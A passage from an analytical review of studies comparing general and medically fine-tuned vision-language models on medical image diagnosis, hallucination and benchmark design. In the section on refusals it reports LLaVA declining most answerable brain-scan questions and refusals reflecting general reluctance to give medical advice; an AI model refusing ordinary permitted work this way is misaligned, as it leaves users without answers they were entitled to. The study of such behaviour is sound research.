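*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) included a newer pair, Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, both with four billion parameters. It also compared LLaVA 1.6 with LLaVA-Med 1.5. That pair is less exact because the version numbers differ, so the models may differ in more than medical training.

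The models had to recognise brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma on photographs of skin lesions, and invasive ductal carcinoma, a form of breast cancer, on small images of tissue. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without. The researchers asked about every image in six ways:

- two multiple-choice questions with the same options in opposite orders
- "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?"
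- a direct question about the disease, with and without a list of signs to look for

They ran each question once with the instruction to answer in one word and once without it. GPT-5.1 then sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and refused.

The table gives the average F1 score for one-word answers, with refusals counted as errors. The percentages in brackets are the share of answers that were correct, excluding refusals.

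| Task | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 70 (63%) | 83 (79%) | 66 (69%) | 25 (58%) |
| Pneumonia | 54 (59%) | 59 (70%) | 35 (56%) | 44 (50%) |
| Skin cancer | 42 (50%) | 60 (58%) | 36 (50%) | 38 (49%) |
| Breast cancer | 51 (52%) | 38 (51%) | 13 (51%) | 23 (51%) |

On brain tumours, MedGemma did clearly better than Gemma, while LLaVA-Med did worse than LLaVA. On the harder tasks, most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On breast tissue, no model did better than chance, although MedGemma and LLaVA-Med were both trained on microscope images of tissue.

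The F1 scores exaggerate some of the differences. With equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, a model that labels every image diseased scores 66.7 and one that labels every image healthy scores 0, although both are right half of the time. LLaVA-Med scored 25 on brain tumours mainly because it answered "no tumour" too often. It labelled every scan healthy in response to both direct questions. LLaVA and LLaVA-Med differ by 41 points in F1 but only 11 points in accuracy.

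On pneumonia, LLaVA-Med did not distinguish between the images. It called every X-ray healthy on the two multiple-choice questions and diseased on the other four. Its F1 score of 44 is higher than LLaVA's 35, even though LLaVA did give different answers for different images.

The wording of the question also made a large difference for the other models. MedGemma was right on 56% of the chest X-rays when "Pneumonia" was the first option and on 75% when it was the second. McLaughlin and colleagues averaged over all six questions, whereas Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model. MedGemma looks better when each model is judged on its best question for one-word answers. It was then right on 90% of the brain scans, 76% of the chest X-rays and 64% of the skin lesions, compared with 71%, 56% and 46% for Gemma. LLaVA-Med's best result on brain tumours was 77%, compared with 85% for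 LLaVA.

These figures are somewhat too high for every model because the best question was chosen using the test images themselves. Each figure also has a margin of error of up to about ten points. Even so, MedGemma's lead of 18 to 20 points on three tasks is probably a real improvement. McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical training brings no consistent benefit. That is true of the two pairs together but understates MedGemma's improvement, which may have come from Google adapting the vision encoder as well as the language model.

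The researchers also checked whether the encoders' vectors for healthy and diseased images formed separate groups. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It averaged 0.10 for the brain scans and 0.026 for the chest X-rays. LLaVA-Med's encoder did not consistently separate the images better than LLaVA's. But a low score doesn't prove that the vectors lack diagnostic information, since MedGemma still diagnosed up to 76% of the chest X-rays correctly.

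In a further test, the models described each image freely and GPT-5.1 made a diagnosis from the description alone. For pneumonia, Gemma's descriptions led to an F1 score of 65 and MedGemma's to 64, so the medical model had no advantage here. For skin cancer, Gemma's score rose from 42 to 65. McLaughlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can detect more than their answers to direct questions show. But diagnosing nearly every image as "diseased" would also give an F1 score of 65.

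### Refusals before and after medical training

If the labels never contain an abstention, training on them should make a model abstain less often. The refusals in this experiment seem to test this directly, but the results depend heavily on the answer format.

| Question and format | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this image contain pneumonia?", one word | 84% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
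| The same question, free answer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All questions and tasks, one word | 22% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| All questions and tasks, free answer | 20% | 38% | 72% | 11% |

Medical training changed when Gemma refused, but did not remove its ability to refuse. The first row alone suggests strongly that training removed Gemma's caution, but the second row shows the opposite for the same two models and the same X-rays. Over all the free answers, MedGemma refused nearly twice as often as Gemma.

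LLaVA and LLaVA-Med fit the idea of lost abstention better. On brain tumours, the four questions without answer options produced 400 free answers from each model:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 35 | 3 | 362 |
| LLaVA-Med | 218 | 174 | 8 |

LLaVA almost always refused to answer, but was nearly always right when it did answer. LLaVA-Med almost always answered and was wrong 44% of the time, as expected of a model trained on confident answers to every question. However, LLaVA also refused many questions it could have answered, since it was right 68% of the time when it had to reply to the same four questions in one word.

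Whether refusing is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. The second version of Radiology's Last Exam deducts as much for a confident error as it awards for a correct answer. Under that rule, LLaVA would score 32 points on these questions and LLaVA-Med 44. Gemma's one-word answers to the direct pneumonia question show the same trade-off. Gemma answered only 16 times and was right 15 times, while MedGemma was right 72 times and wrong 27 times. Gemma would outscore MedGemma only if the penalty for an error were more than about 2.2 times the credit for a correct answer.

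These results do not establish that medical training made models worse at abstaining when they should. Every image had a correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether a model can tell when an image lacks the necessary information. Many refusals may reflect a general reluctance to give medical advice, which has little to do with what the model can see. GPT-5.1 also counted unclassifiable answers as refusals. About three quarters of LLaVA-Med's refusals in free answers came from the two multiple-choice questions about breast cancer, where GPT-5.1 classified every answer as a refusal. This suggests that LLaVA-Med was having trouble with the answer format more than being cautious.

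### Swapping the image

One way to test whether a model declines to answer when it should is to pair a question with the wrong image. Wu, Kim and Wu (2024), in *Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering*, did this with 817 questions from existing medical test sets, for example by showing an unrelated image with a question about the main finding under the microscope. The correct option was "I do not know".

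LLaVA-Med answered five questions correctly (0.61%), and its exact base model answered seven (0.86%). The researchers let each model output only one token, and both usually began a sentence with a word such as "The" instead of giving a letter. LLaVA-Med failed to name an option 793 times and its base model 727 times, so these scores provide almost no evidence of whether either model recognised the wrong image.

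Three other versions of LLaVA-Med are more informative, because training on PathVQA, SLAKE or VQA-RAD made them give usable answers more often. When they named an option, they still chose "I do not know" correctly only 8% to 11% of the time. A newer general model of the same size, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, was right on 52.3% of all the questions. It had a different language model and different general training, so the gap cannot be attributed to medical data alone.

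The choice of prompt favoured the newer general models. Wu and colleagues tried 15 wordings on LLaVA-v1.5-13B and used the best one for every model. That prompt told the model not to share false information if it didn't know the answer, and raised LLaVA-v1.5-13B's average accuracy to 55.4%, from 14.6% with a plain prompt. Jeong and colleagues had warned against tuning a prompt for the medical model only, but here the prompt was tuned only for a general model.

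Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MedVH*, tested eight models on chest X-rays. In one test, they replaced the X-ray with a different kind of medical image, such as a photograph of a retina, or with an X-ray of another part of the body. The correct option was then "This is not a suitable question for the image". The table also covers their other tests for four of the models. CheXagent is a VLM made for chest X-rays.

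| Measure | LLaVA-13B | LLaVA-Med-7B | CheXagent-8B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "no" about an absent abnormality | 4.4% | 17.0% | 37.8% | 32.4% |
| Rejects a swapped image | 1.4% | 11.0% | 15.4% | 97.8% |
| Chooses "None of the above" when no option fits | 47.8% | 2.8% | 25.8% | 24.4% |
| Rejects a question with a false premise | 2.0% | 0.4% | 18.2% | 35.6% |
| Diseases in its reports that are not in the image (lower is better) | 76.0% | 73.7% | 46.1% | 66.5% |

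Gu and colleagues conclude that medical VLMs often hallucinate more than general ones. In the test with swapped images, the medical models hallucinated more than GPT-4V, but all four did better than the other two general models, LLaVA and MiniGPT. GPT-4V may have rejected too many images, since it answered only 24.4% of the questions correctly with the right image, compared with 41.0% for CheXagent.

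LLaVA-Med did better than LLaVA on swapped images but far worse when the correct option was "None of the above". Gu and colleagues noticed that LLaVA tended to pick that phrase. When they replaced the option for swapped images with it, LLaVA's score rose considerably and GPT-4V's fell. LLaVA-Med and LLaVA also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of medical training.

The results on written reports point against the study's conclusion. The models wrote reports on 200 chest X-rays, and an automatic tool identified the diseases they mentioned. CheXagent invented fewer diseases than any general model and found more of those present. Still, almost half of the diseases in its reports were absent from the image. CheXagent may also have had an advantage, because the X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection developers often use to train chest X-ray models.

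### General models against medical models

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which compares seven general and four medical models on seven tasks, reports the largest advantage for general models. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The published test statistic implies that the general model scored higher in 27 of the 28 possible general-medical pairings.

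The gap is large, but it does not measure the effect of medical training. The general models included large commercial systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 87.6% with an ordinary prompt and more than 97% with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The medical models were much smaller, and some, such as MedAlpaca-13B, were built from the older LLaMA. MedGemma's scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. Comparing group medians does not show whether any medical model did worse than the model it was built from.

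The tasks also came from Med-HALT, a text-only benchmark. Three test reasoning, such as identifying nonsensical medical questions. The other four require the model to give the title or web address of a research article. A large general model may have memorised more of these titles and addresses, but that does not affect whether a VLM reports a finding that is not there on a scan.

The researchers conclude that safety comes from broad training and reasoning ability rather than specialisation. Their prompting results offer some support, since step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons. Physicians also traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than missing knowledge. A large general model may well be the safer option for a hospital choosing between finished models, but the comparison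 is of little help to a developer deciding whether to adapt a particular model.

### Why controlled experiments found gains

The results for LLaVA-Med hardly contradict the controlled experiments, since Cheng and colleagues also found that its training data lowered a student model's accuracy or raised it only slightly, depending on the procedure. The large gains in controlled experiments came from PubMedVision and from AdaMLLM's data. None of the comparisons above includes a model trained on either, so the disappointing record of released VLMs partly reflects older data.

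Prompts can account for some of the remaining difference. In the brain tumour test, MedGemma did best on the multiple-choice question that listed "Tumour" first, where it led Gemma by 28 points. When each model is scored on its own best question, the lead falls to 19 points. Giving the base model and the student the same prompt can therefore overstate the gain, especially if the student was trained on a similar format. An unsuitable prompt may be one reason why Cheng and colleagues' base model scored at about chance on the yes/no questions in PathVQA.

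The strength of the base model matters too. Jeong and colleagues point out that open datasets of general training text often already include PubMed articles, the main source of medical training data. A strong general model may therefore gain little from training on them again. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found smaller gains for their strongest student. A strong base can't explain LLaVA-Med's results, because the first LLaVA was weak and had plenty of room to improve. MedGemma improved even though its base was much newer.

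Many tests also resemble the training data, which can make a gain look more general than it is. The clearest case is Li and colleagues' test for LLaVA-Med. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the same kind of text as the training conversations, then graded the models' answers, so a model that had learned to write like GPT-4 had an advantage. It could even earn credit for unsupported details, such as one reference answer's claim that an X-ray was from the second day in hospital.

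PMC-VQA has a similar problem, because a language model wrote its questions from the captions of article figures, which are also the source of the text in PubMedVision. If a test question asked what had happened to a haemorrhage, a student model trained on captions like the one about complete resorption would probably choose "It has resorbed", and the test would count this unsupported answer as correct. Wu et al. and Gu et al. both took some of their questions from PMC-VQA, so even tests designed to measure hallucination can have this fault. MedHEval, another hallucination benchmark for medical VLMs, also has items written without the image.

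The overlap in VQA-RAD is more direct, because some of its training examples also appear in its test set, as the Med-Flamingo paper had already noted. Jeong and colleagues removed these examples before their comparison. On the official split, a model can score higher by remembering answers. This affects any student or generator trained on VQA-RAD, including AdaMLLM's synthesiser.

A model that improves on one test may also get worse on others. Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Spectral LoRA* that models trained on one medical dataset often got worse on others, and that simply mixing the datasets caused interference between them. They used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. One model trained on a medical dataset and then on PathVQA lost more than half of its original accuracy, which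 testing on PathVQA alone would not have shown. Their own method, which divides the added parameters among several specialised parts, reduced the loss to about 5%.

A simple check is to run the test without images. If a model does almost as well from the wording alone, a gain on that test is weak evidence of better perception. McLaughlin and colleagues cite Asadi and colleagues (2026), who found that text-only models can do well on questions about chest X-rays.

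A test can pass this check and still depend on the training data. PMC-VQA passes because GPT-4 could not answer its questions from the wording alone, but its correct answers still come from the captions. McLaughlin and colleagues' brain-scan test is more independent, because radiologists annotated the images directly. The researchers also worded their questions more simply than those in the models' medical training, so MedGemma's gain on that task is less likely to come from familiarity with the format.
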